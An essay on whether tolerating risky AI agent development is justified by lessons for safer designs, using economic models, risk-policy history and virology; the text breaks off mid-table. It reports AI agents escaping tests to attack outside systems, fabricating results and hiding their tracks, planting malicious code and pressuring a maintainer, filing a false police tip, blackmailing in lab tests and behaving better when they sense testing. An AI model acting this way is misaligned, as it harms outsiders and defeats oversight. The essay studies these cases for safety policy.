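# Whether risky AI development can be justified by what it teaches safer approaches

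## The argument and its six premises

The argument from learning is that society should tolerate a dangerous way of building AI because it teaches people how to build AI more safely. Its defenders often add that stopping the dangerous work would delay the benefits of AI. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky applied the same reasoning to nuclear power in the 1970s, and economists have recently put it into mathematical models. Opponents answer that some mistakes leave no one able to learn from them, and that an industry may have grown too large to redirect by the time people learn the lessons.

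### Two ways of building AI

A path is any way of building AI (an architecture, a training method, a style of deployment) that developers can pursue instead of another or alongside it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) compares two paths. The leading companies have taken the first, which is to build agents, systems that plan, act and pursue goals with little human direction across nearly all the tasks that people do. Developers train these systems partly by reinforcement learning, which means rewarding them for good results, much as one trains an animal.

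On the other path, developers would build what Bengio and colleagues call Scientist AI. One component would generate theories to explain data, and another would answer questions with probabilities. Developers would not reward the system for the effects of its answers, and it would keep no memory between questions. Scientists could use it to form hypotheses and plan experiments. Companies could use it to check an agent's planned actions and block any that seem too likely to cause harm.

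Critics of AI agents can cite many incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software when the models broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the immediate consequences were limited and that many people called the incident a warning shot. Two months earlier METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had published a study that drew on non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including some in which they fabricated results or tried to cover their tracks. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and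 coordinating?*, Bengio attributes this behaviour to how companies train their models and thinks a different training method could correct it.

So agents are the risky path of this pair, and question-answering systems are the safer one. "Risky" and "safer" mean only that expected harm (the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability) is higher or lower on present evidence, and either judgment may prove wrong.

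The evidence for Scientist AI is still largely theoretical. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, provided that dangerous predictors are rare among the possible ones and that training does not favour them. They do not cover misuse by people or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. They give requirements for the key step of sorting training text into facts and mere claims, but no finished algorithm. Their guarantees also do not stop anyone from building the predictor into an agent. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) counts even a question-answering system in a persistent world as an agent, one whose only actions are text, and describes strong economic pressure towards autonomy.

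Judging a path therefore requires considering how people will probably use the technology, and the two paths may differ less in that respect than their designs suggest. Agents could also prove safer than they look. Companies use them widely enough to reveal their faults, whereas a design without a finished algorithm cannot yet be run to find its faults.

### What toleration means

Tolerating a risky path means not stopping it, which is a weaker commitment than funding it or working on it. A government can leave agents legal and spend its whole research budget on Scientist AI, and an engineer can oppose a ban while refusing to build agents. Lessons that justify not banning a risky path may not justify subsidizing it, because a subsidy uses money that could have gone to the safer path.

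Research is also distinct from deployment, and permission to study a system does not include permission to sell it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, finds that risk management has tended to work better and provoke less dispute when the risks come from scientific research than when they come from technology already in use. The distinction is less clear in AI. The attack on Hugging Face came out of a test, and Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. A rule that permitted research and forbade deployment would have allowed that test unless it set further conditions.

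### The premises

Set out in full, the argument has six premises:

1. The risky path yields information about harm or about safety.
2. Society cannot get that information as well, or as soon, elsewhere.
3. The information transfers: people can use on the safer path a fact or method that they learned on the risky one.
4. People can undo mistakes, and society can still change paths.
5. The lessons and the earlier benefits outweigh the expected harm, compared with the best alternative policy.
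6. Those who learn the lessons will share them, others will act on them, and society may fairly impose the risk on the people exposed to it.

Few would dispute premise 1 for agents, given the METR study and the events of July. Premise 2 is harder to establish. Learning by use means finding out about harms by using a system in the world. Laboratory learning means finding out through research and testing, without real-world use. Learning by waiting means gaining knowledge that comes with time, however widely people use the technology. An advocate of toleration has to show that laboratory learning and learning by waiting would not have been enough.

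One reason to doubt that laboratory work is enough is that safety researchers may need powerful systems to study. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats this as a problem of timing. Stronger models can make safety research more productive, but waiting for them leaves no protection against the hazards that come earlier. If research is equally productive at every level of capability, and its lessons stay fully useful as models advance, it is best to do the research before developing further. Developing first can be justified only if research becomes more productive as capability rises, or if its lessons become outdated. Outdated lessons would also be a problem for the argument, because knowledge that doesn't apply to the next generation of agents may not apply to a different development path either (premise 3).

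Premise 4 can fail through irreversibility or lock-in. A step is irreversible if nobody can undo it after it proves to be a mistake. Lock-in occurs when society could change paths in principle, but doing so is too difficult in practice. Both put premise 4 in tension with premise 1. As *Social Control of Technological Risks* recounts, scholars have recognised since the 1970s that the conditions in which a society understands a technology conflict with those in which it can control it. Society learns about a technology through wide use, which also makes the technology hard to withdraw.

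People who make the argument tend to neglect the last words of premise 5. Toleration may well do better than a total ban, but it also has to do better than milder policies, such as the small-scale experiments that Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends instead of a pause. Also, if the early benefits alone outweigh the harm, an ordinary comparison of harms and benefits justifies toleration without any appeal to learning.

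The evidence from the July incident on premise 6 is mixed. OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports within weeks, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI still had not disclosed some things. Even full publication would not settle whether it was fair for Hugging Face to bear a risk that another company had chosen to take.

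### When information is worth having

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) uses a two-period model, simplified here. Suppose that a path brings a benefit *b* of 10 a year, but may be harmful, in which case it also does damage *d* of 30 a year. Let the prior *p*, the probability that people assign to harm before the evidence comes in, be 0.4. The expected value of a year on the path is the average of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities, which is *b* − *pd* = 10 − 12 = −2. Anyone deciding about a single year should therefore refuse.

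Now let the path run for a year, let everybody learn at the end of it whether the path is harmful, and let them stop if it is. The second year is then worth 10 with probability 0.6, and nothing otherwise. A benefit next year counts for less than the same benefit today, and the discount factor β, here 0.9, fixes how much less. The total is:

*b* − *pd* + β(1 − *p*)*b* = −2 + 0.9 × 0.6 × 10 = 3.4

Society accepts an expected loss of 2 in the first year and gets information worth 5.4, so the path is a good bet over two years even though it looked like a bad one over a single year. This is the simplest form of the argument from learning, and it is sound on these assumptions.

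The value of information is how much better a decision turns out, on average, because somebody learned something before making it. Here the decision is whether to continue for a second year. If nobody can stop the path once it has started, the second year also has an expected value of −2, the total falls to −3.8, and learning the truth helps no one. The information is also worthless if the damage is mild. With *d* at 8, even a harmful path yields a gain of 2 a year, so people would continue whatever they learned. If a laboratory could answer the question within the same year, with the path closed, society would have the 5.4 without the first year's expected loss of 2.

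Evidence is seldom so clear. Suppose a harmful path has only an even chance of causing visible damage in the first year, and none appears. The prior probability of harm was 0.4. Half of that would have come with visible damage, so 0.2 is left, against 0.6 for a harmless path. The new probability of harm is 0.2 divided by 0.8, or 0.25. The expected value of another year rises from −2 to 2.5, which reverses the decision. But this result is only as reliable as the guess that harm had an even chance of showing. Some of the agents in METR's study tried to hide what they had done, and the better agents get at this, the less anyone should conclude from a year without visible damage.

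So far, the argument has assumed a single decision-maker who counts every gain and loss. In practice, decisions have externalities, which are harms or benefits that fall on people other than those who decide. Suppose a developer collects the whole benefit of 10 a year but bears only a quarter of the damage, or 7.5. The developer still gains 2.5 a year after discovering that the path is harmful, so the discovery that should make society stop gives the developer no reason to stop. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) shows more generally that firms adopt a new technology at an inefficient pace when they do not bear all the damage it does to society.

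When there is also a safer path, information from the risky one can help in another way, because people may use it to improve the safer system. That could happen even if the risky path never stops, but it would do limited good unless people then switched to the safer path.

### Trial and error against precaution

In April 1979, days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Wildavsky wrote to the journal *American Scientist* to defend his article "No Risk Is the Highest Risk of All". He objected to a rule he called "trial without error", which forbids trying anything new without a guarantee against mistakes. Wildavsky (1979) wrote in *Trial Without Error* that "Without error there is no learning." The first models of a technology are rarely reliable, and they improve because people find and correct their faults. Fewer trials mean fewer mistakes to learn from, so more faults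 remain.

He also distinguished anticipation, which means preventing harms, from resilience, the capacity to overcome them afterwards. He wanted a balance that leaned towards resilience, because the harms one can imagine are endless and guarding against all of them uses up the resources needed to deal with the few that happen.

Wildavsky was less permissive than his reputation suggests. He thought resilience relied on variety, and wrote that he would want to limit nuclear power if it looked likely to dominate the energy industry. Applying that test to AI means asking whether agents already dominate, and they may well. A year earlier, in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had accepted that where the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause catastrophe, society must anticipate the difficulties "from which we could not recover". In his later book,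 *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky still agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm.

*Searching for (AI) Safety* (2024), a post from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, applies the book's central idea to AI. It argues that nobody can simply choose safety, because society has to search for it, and that the search cannot proceed apart from AI progress. The first claim is persuasive, but the second assumes premise 2, since a search might go just as well on a path other than the riskiest.

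The policy writer Adam Thierer turned the same tradition into a rule for regulators. *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Thierer, 2022) argues that the law should permit experiments with AI by default and deal with harm afterwards, through lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection. In his view, precautionary rules block useful products and still miss unforeseen harms. He makes an exception for harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb", and applies it to autonomous weapons. The exception is wide because a harm needs to meet only one of these conditions. Writing in May 2022, before ChatGPT, Thierer thought that the vast majority of AI technologies fell outside it. Much of the current disagreement between the two sides is about whether today's agents do too.

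The opposing tradition is the precautionary principle, which has a weaker and a stronger form. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The stronger Wingspread Statement of 1998 puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics programme at the University of Texas, doubts that the principle gives much guidance on AI and relays two criticisms by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. He calls the principle hopelessly vague, and he finds it incoherent because it does not weigh the harm that restrictions can do, for instance by holding back vaccines.

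Sunstein's second point is a much stronger objection to Wingspread than to Rio. A person could accept both the Rio wording and all six premises, because the Rio wording rules out only one excuse for inaction. Bengio and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle for AI agents on narrower grounds. When a catastrophe would be extremely severe and nobody knows how likely it is, they want people to evaluate the risk before taking it, as scientists have done with research that makes pathogens more dangerous.

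In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter in the same spirit. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months, and to use the time to write shared safety protocols. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) consider the letter premature in hindsight, but point out in *Technology Speed Limits* that learning was a key part of its rationale. The letter's supporters and critics both wanted to learn before going further, but they disagreed about where the knowledge would come from. According to *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's work, a pause makes sense if people can learn about the harms while it lasts, but Gans doubts that they can learn about misinformation or lost jobs without releasing AI into the market.

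## Whether the risky path is needed for learning

Gans is doubtful about a pause because he doubts that researchers can discover the harms of AI in a laboratory. If they can, society doesn't need to take a risky path to learn about them. Premise 2, that society could not get the information as well or as soon elsewhere, holds for only some kinds of harm.

### Three ways of learning

A government has different ways to get more laboratory learning, learning by use and learning by waiting. It can pay researchers to do more laboratory work without any public use of the system. To get more learning by use, it has to let more people use the system or let them use it for more things. Learning by waiting takes time for the long-term effects of older systems to emerge or for theory to advance, and people forgo benefits in the meantime.

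In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, uncertainty about harm shrinks over time, no matter how little people use the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning", while Koh and Sanguanmoo classify the model as learning by waiting. The two interpretations share the same mathematics but imply different policies. A pause produces lab learning only if somebody does the research during it, so Gans pairs delay with measures to ensure that the learning happens.

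Sandboxes, which are supervised trials on a limited scale, are harder to classify. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator first choose between releasing a system immediately and testing it in a sandbox, then use the sandbox results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. Koh and Sanguanmoo count an earlier version of this model as learning by doing. Gans points out that the model's trial produces evidence without real adoption. Both descriptions are fair, because a sandbox can include anything from a handful of testers to a whole city.

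Some facts can be learned only by using a system over a long period. For example, a side effect may appear only in people who have relied on the system for years. Koh and Sanguanmoo observe that neither wide use today nor waiting with the system switched off would reveal such an effect.

The advice to adopt a technology now or wait can reverse depending on which of these ways of learning applies. In Gans's model, if people can withdraw a technology that proves harmful, learning by use is a reason to adopt it sooner, because adoption is the only source of evidence. Laboratory learning gives no such reason, so people should adopt at once if that looks worthwhile on present evidence and otherwise wait for the laboratory's result. If they cannot withdraw the technology, either kind of learning can justify delay. Two people who agree on every probability of harm may therefore disagree about policy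 only because one trusts laboratories more.

### Adopting in order to learn

The case for adopting early is at its clearest in the version of the model where people can reverse their decision. In the first of two years, people use the technology to some extent *x*, from 0 for no use to 1 for full use. They get a benefit of *xb* and, if the technology is harmful, suffer damage of *xd*. Gans assumes that a harmful technology produces visible evidence of harm with probability *x*, and that a harmless one never causes a false alarm. If the year passes without such evidence, the new probability of harm is:

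*p*(1 − *x*) / (*p*(1 − *x*) + 1 − *p*)

This is the same rule as in the earlier example of a year without visible harm, with *x* replacing the even chance that harm would show. After a year of full use without visible harm, the probability of harm is zero.

Let *b* be 1, *d* be 4 and β be 0.9. Without learning, a year on the path has an expected value of 1 − 4*p*, so adoption is worthwhile only if *p* is below 0.25. Someone who puts *p* at 0.3 expects to lose 0.2 a year and is, in Gans's terms, a pessimist.

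If a year of full use settles the matter, the same pessimist should adopt. The formula from the earlier two-year example now gives:

*b* − *pd* + β(1 − *p*)*b* = −0.2 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.43

As before, the trial is worthwhile because people can stop. They lose 3 only once if the technology is harmful, and gain 1.9 over the two years if it is harmless.

Setting the total to zero gives the highest prior at which the trial is still worth having:

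*p* = (1 + β)*b* / (*d* + β*b*) = 1.9 / 4.9 ≈ 0.39

The January 2024 draft of Gans's paper has a minus sign in the denominator where the payoff in the same proof requires a plus. The error would move the cutoff in this example to 0.61, and someone who relied on that cutoff and adopted at *p* = 0.5 would expect to lose 0.55. With the correct sign, learning still raises the cutoff, from 0.25 to 0.39, and people whose priors lie between those figures should adopt in order to learn. In the version published in *Economic Policy* in 2025, Gans kept the general conclusion that learning by use favours faster adoption.

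The model has the odd implication that a cautious, small-scale trial can be worse than no trial. At *p* = 0.3, a first year at less than about 22 per cent of full use cannot change anyone's decision, because even a year without detected harm would leave the probability of harm above 0.25. A trial becomes worthwhile at about 30 per cent of full use and is most valuable at 100 per cent. This is hard to reconcile with the preference for small-scale experiments that Gans expressed in Project Syndicate. The implication comes from the assumption that the chance of detecting a harm rises in proportion to use, but a small group of closely observed users might well reveal more than a large, unobserved group.

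### What real use has to beat

To compare the options, let *q* be the chance that the first year reveals a harm if there is one, and let *q* no longer depend on the amount of use. The value over two years becomes:

*x*(*b* − *pd*) + β(*b* − *pd* + *pq*(*d* − *b*))

If the second bracket is negative, people will stop after the first year whatever they see, so the bracket counts as zero. The term *pq*(*d* − *b*) is what the evidence contributes, which is the chance of catching a harmful technology multiplied by the loss people avoid by stopping it. In a laboratory *x* is zero, so the first part of the formula is also zero and nobody bears the first year's expected loss. If *p* is 0.3, the other numbers are the same as before, and the cost of the research is left out, the options compare as follows.

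| First year | Use | Chance of finding a harm | Value over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full use, all harm comes to light | 100% | 100% | 0.43 |
| Full use, half comes to light | 100% | 50% | 0.03 |
| Small trial, detection in proportion to use | 10% | 10% | −0.02 |
| Small trial under close observation | 10% | 90% | 0.53 |
| Laboratory only | 0% | 50% | 0.23 |
| Laboratory only | 0% | 75% | 0.43 |
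| Laboratory only | 0% | 100% | 0.63 |

In this example, a laboratory that finds three-quarters of the harms is as good as a year of full use that finds all of them. More generally, a useful laboratory is the better choice unless full use finds at least about 25 percentage points more of the harms. What full use teaches can therefore justify it only if it catches enough of the harms laboratories miss to outweigh the damage done while people are looking for them.

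Real use does not reveal every harm either. Gans recognises that his result depends on the first year resolving all the uncertainty, and suggests that a weaker condition would be enough, namely that a year without visible harm would persuade even a pessimist to continue. In the example, that condition is too weak. If full use reveals only 30 per cent of harms, a year without visible harm lowers the probability of harm from 0.3 to 0.23, just enough to make continuing worthwhile. But the whole trial is still worth −0.14, because the small improvement in the second year does not make up for the loss in the first. The trial breaks even only if a year of full use reveals about 47 per cent of harms.

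Nobody knows the true figure for AI agents, but there is reason to doubt that it is close to 100 per cent. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the tests to the internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three of the cases in July. In August it found that the search had missed a batch of transcripts, which contained a fourth case from January. That intrusion had gone unnoticed for months, even though Anthropic had the transcript on file and had just searched for such cases. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, which suggests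 that such cases are rare. Most organisations that use agents could not afford a search on that scale.

### Flawed models made for study

Biologists study human disease in "model organisms" such as mice and fruit flies. AI researchers have borrowed the term for an AI model, usually a small one, that they have made faulty on purpose to study the fault. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on bad advice about a single subject, such as medicine. The models then gave harmful answers to questions on unrelated subjects, in some cases up to 40 per cent of the time. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is tiny by current standards and poses little danger.

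Researchers can also use planted faults to test their methods. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the automated scoring used in its training, and to conceal that it did so. They then asked four teams who knew nothing about this to find out what was wrong with the model. Three teams found the hidden objective. The fourth team failed; it could question the model but had no access to its inner workings or training data.

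This sort of evidence has to come from the laboratory, because people who investigate a commercial model don't know how many faults there are to find. If they find none, either the model is sound or the investigation was poor. Researchers who planted a fault themselves know it is there, so they can measure how often a method finds it, which gives an estimate of *q*. Four teams are far too few for a good estimate, and a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

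Laboratory tests also find faults that nobody planted. Anthropic put leading models in invented situations where they could achieve their goals through blackmail, corporate espionage or worse, and found that they sometimes did. In its later case studies, agents altered records, hid a change to a program or coached a human go-between. The company reports substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. It discovered the problem without anyone actually being blackmailed, and could start work on a remedy before a customer ran into it.

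### The July 2026 test and its closed replication

In July 2026, the month of the attack on Hugging Face, a government test also went wrong. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) evaluates advanced models for dangerous abilities. To see what a model could do in an attacker's hands, it ran its cybersecurity tests with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent acted without permission against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one challenge, which was tested with several models. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

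Most of the trouble came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model caused trouble in 9 of the 43 runs in which AISI used it. The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In the worst run, the model went outside that network and tried to slip malicious code into a real software project. It created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, and also tried to trick other AI assistants. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted, but the maintainer had no part in the test and had not agreed to be a target.

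An advocate of toleration could cite this as a clear case of learning by use, since live access revealed serious misconduct that researchers have since studied closely. AISI's follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), comes close to testing whether live access was needed. It recreated the situation without an internet connection, using a simulator to invent a realistic response whenever a model tried to act online.

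When a long task outgrows the amount of text that a model can handle, software condenses the earlier work into a summary, and the model continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack in the original run and made versions of it with up to 16 added pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With each version, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task, and they also let it carry on working.

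With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when Järviniemi and colleagues let it continue, it attacked in every run they observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. They think this points to "motivated reasoning", in which the model arrives at whatever belief lets it finish the task. For instance, it inferred from a file of instructions for AI coding assistants that the maintainer must be an AI agent, although human programmers use such files too. All the plainly invalid inferences they found pointed towards the maintainer being simulated.

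Researchers learned much more from the closed experiments than from the live incident. The live run showed that the model attacked a real person while describing that person as simulated. The closed experiments showed that correcting the description did not stop the attack, and that the model's answers to direct questions were poor predictors of its behavior. Researchers could find that out only by running the same moment many times with small changes, which nobody could do to a real maintainer.

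The researchers then built 100 varied scenarios and tested eight models on them. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, compared with 32 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 8 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 7 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Two later Anthropic models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in at most 1 per cent of runs, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

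So a closed test can show this misconduct, and would probably have shown it in July. Mythos 5 behaved badly in 9 of 43 runs of the original live challenge. If it had behaved the same way in a closed version, ten runs would have had about a 90 per cent chance of producing at least one bad run. The researchers did have the benefit of hindsight, since they designed their scenarios after the incident and knew what to look for. Accidents do suggest ideas that nobody would otherwise have had, but AISI could have noticed an agent attacking an outsider without a new idea. It needed only an imitation of the internet good enough for the agent to try, and somebody reading the logs.

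The live incident in July showed that a model can attack a real target while describing it as simulated, which would have been hard to learn from a closed test. In a closed test that description is correct, so a developer could use it to dismiss the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues now advise evaluators to treat misconduct in a simulation as important evidence even when the model's reasoning shows awareness of the simulation. This is a valuable lesson about how to interpret closed tests, and evaluators who have learned it can apply it without another attack on a real victim.

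### Anthropic's October review

Three months later Anthropic published its own review, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which sorts the conduct into four kinds. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to escape limits on its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the real-world impact was minimal and that these cases were much less severe than the earlier intrusions.

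Even an experiment with minimal impact affects somebody, and that can be someone who does not know about it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) recounts that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carrying them out. One of the pages belonged to the Philadelphia police, and the model submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, so they had the invented tip for nearly twelve weeks without knowing about the experiment.

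Anthropic could have run a closed version of this exercise by saving copies of the same random pages and letting the model fill in forms that sent nothing. Copying the pages would have preserved the random selection, which was the useful part because few test designers would have thought to include a police tip line. Some of the other conduct is harder to reproduce. To test whether a model will get round a payment barrier, researchers need a barrier that responds realistically, flaws included, and a copy may lack the flaw that the model would have exploited.

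Both organisations have since given up live internet access for at least some of this work. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations. According to Anthropic, AISI no longer gives models open internet access as standard in its cyber tests. The two organisations would miss any lost knowledge most, and they evidently thought they could do without it. Their decisions do not prove that closed tests teach as much, because they may have accepted a loss of knowledge to protect outsiders.

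### What closed tests miss

A closed test is informative only if models behave in it as they would elsewhere, but models increasingly notice when they are in one. In 89 per cent of runs of the AISI scenarios, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning contained statements that the responses to its actions were fabricated. The figure was 24 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and below 10 per cent for every other model. Järviniemi and colleagues explain that this can distort results in either direction. The test exaggerates the danger if a model attacks more freely because it believes its targets are simulated, and conceals the danger if a model behaves better than usual because it suspects its conduct is being tested.

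The second distortion makes the good results hard to interpret. The later Anthropic models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they also showed much more awareness that someone might be testing their alignment (whether they reliably act as people intend). Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned that possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. The improvement may come from better training, better detection of tests or both, and Järviniemi and colleagues do not claim to know which. The same doubt applies to any reported progress on misconduct in laboratory tests, including Anthropic's on blackmail.

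This is the best argument for learning by use, because commercial customers give a model real work, so there is no test for it to detect. But the argument has two weaknesses. In the live July test, Mythos 5 described real people as simulated, so contact with the real world did not stop it from believing it was in a simulation. A developer can also observe a model doing real work without releasing it to the public, by recording what it does for the developer's own staff and blocking any action that would affect outsiders until a person approves it.

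Results from weak models can also mislead. In the AISI scenarios, GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 7 per cent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent. Among Anthropic's models, the rate rose from 8 per cent for Opus 4.8 to 60 per cent for Mythos 5. Anyone who had tested only GPT-5.5 might have concluded that there was nothing to worry about. Reading its reasoning would have helped. GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because of practical obstacles, such as trouble carrying out the attack, which more capable models are likely to overcome, whereas Opus 5 mostly gave up because the attack was harmful or out of bounds.

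So laboratories need strong models to study, which fits the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that safety work speeds up once the real system exists. This is a reason to build strong models but little reason to release them, since every figure in the last paragraph came from strong models in a closed environment. An opponent of agents has to concede at most that somebody must go partway down the risky path, building strong agents to learn how they behave without selling them.

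Laboratories are worst at measuring social effects. Gans argues that laboratory findings carry over when the same process operates inside and outside the laboratory, as it roughly does for drugs or building materials. They carry over less well when the outcome depends on how people respond to the technology and to one another. A laboratory can measure an AI system's direct effect on its users, but not what happens after everyone has adjusted. Gans gives the example of education, where a short study might detect that AI makes students' work harder to assess, which could reduce their motivation. The study would miss the new and more personal ways to learn that the same AI may open up over a longer period. Regulators who relied on it could hold back a system that does no harm. The opposite error is also possible, because a new social media algorithm could look harmless in a brief trial but change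 behaviour once it is widely used.

Some harms are hard to observe because they are rare, and others because they arise only when many people react to a technology and to one another. Suppose a system does something dangerous once in 100,000 uses. A trial of 10,000 uses would miss it nine times in ten, while a million uses would almost certainly reveal it. Wide release provides a million uses, but researchers with enough computing power can get as many by running copies of an agent through simulated tasks. The second kind of harm occurs when, for example, employers cut jobs because their competitors have, or readers stop trusting photographs because so many are fake. No number of separate runs will reveal these harms, so Premise 2 is much more convincing for them than for the misconduct of individual agents.

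Even there, it is not enough to support the argument, because Premise 2 is about the risky path, and people can learn about many social effects by using the safer one. They could learn a good deal about cheating in schools, mass-produced misinformation and dependence on machines for advice from a widely used question-answering system. They would learn much less about what happens when agents replace whole jobs, and there may be no full substitute for putting agents to work to find that out. Trials limited to one industry or region could provide some of the evidence, but people outside the trial would still compete with those inside it, which would make the results harder to interpret. Gans himself thinks that improving the precision of laboratory learning could be a fruitful policy, because it may be the cheapest way to learn.

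### The same dispute in virology

Virologists have long argued about whether dangerous work is necessary for learning. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new properties, and the controversial experiments make a virus more transmissible or more deadly. By 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Supporters held that only such experiments could show whether the virus could spread this way. They also expected the results to help health officials recognise dangerous strains in the wild and prepare vaccines.

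In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani (2014) disputed the claim that such experiments were necessary. They estimated that if ten laboratories did this work for a decade at the usual US safety standards, there would be a nearly 20 per cent risk of at least one worker becoming infected, which could start an outbreak. They also argued that safer methods would do more for public health. Scientists could study single proteins from the virus without making a live one, or compare the genes of strains that had already infected people. Both the risky and the safer methods were laboratory work. The danger was that something would get out, as it did in the AI tests of July 2026, although an escaped flu virus could do far more damage than a false tip or a rejected piece of code.

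Much of the disagreement was about what the experiments were necessary for. Finding out whether a particular set of mutations lets a live virus spread between ferrets requires making the virus and infecting ferrets with it. But the experiments are only one of many ways to prepare for a flu pandemic, and they have to be weighed against the others. Supporters had a strong case that the experiments were needed to answer the question about mutations, but a weaker one when they used this to argue that the experiments were needed to prepare for a pandemic.

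The US government stopped funding certain gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses in October 2014. When it lifted the pause in December 2017, it told reviewers to approve such work only if no equally effective and less risky method could answer the same question. This rule applies premise 2 and puts the burden of proof on the scientists who want to do the experiment. But it is easier to satisfy than it looks, because scientists can define their question so narrowly that only their experiment can answer it.

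The same applies to the July test. Only a test involving a real maintainer could show whether Mythos 5 would attack a real maintainer who had nothing to do with its task. But AISI used fictional maintainers to get most of its answers about how often models attack outsiders, how they come to justify it and what makes them stop.

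## Whether lessons from a risky path carry over to a safer one

Defenders of toleration often take for granted premise 3, that people can apply on the safer path what they learn on the risky one. AISI learned a good deal from its closed experiments about how agents come to justify an attack, but a developer of question-answering systems may have no use for any of it.

### Three ways to learn from another path

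Suppose path A is in use and path B is an alternative. If A turns out to be harmful, society has a reason to move to B, even though nobody has learned anything about B. People may instead discover a hazard on A that B shares, which changes how dangerous B looks too. Or they may develop a method on A that also works on B, such as a way to test a system or prepare its training data.

According to the argument from learning, dangerous work makes safer approaches better. That can happen only if the risky and safer paths share a hazard or a method. Learning which path to choose doesn't change the safer path itself. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) compares two paths, A and B, whose chances of harm are independent, so a year spent entirely on A doesn't change B's risk. Anyone who cites that model to defend tolerating a risky path can claim that it helps us choose between paths,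 but not that it improves the safer one.

### When two risks are linked

Let *b* be 1, *d* be 4 and β be 0.9, as before, and let each path be harmful with probability 0.3. A year on either path then loses 0.2 on average. If the risks were independent, both paths would be harmful with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Suppose instead that this probability is 0.2, perhaps because developers train both kinds of system on the same text.

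Society runs A at full use for a year and finds out whether it is harmful. With probability 0.7, it is safe. The chance that B is harmful while A is safe is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, so the good news about A cuts B's risk from 0.3 to 0.1 / 0.7, or 1/7. A year of B is now worth 1 − 4/7 = 3/7, and B has become worth adopting. Seen from the start, the gain through B is:

0.9 × 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.27

Society lost 0.2 from the year of A, so it is 0.07 ahead before counting any later benefit from A. If the risks were independent, B's risk would still be 0.3 after the good news, so nobody would adopt B and the gain through B would be zero.

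| Chance that both are harmful | B's risk if A proves safe | Gain through B | Gain minus A's first-year loss |
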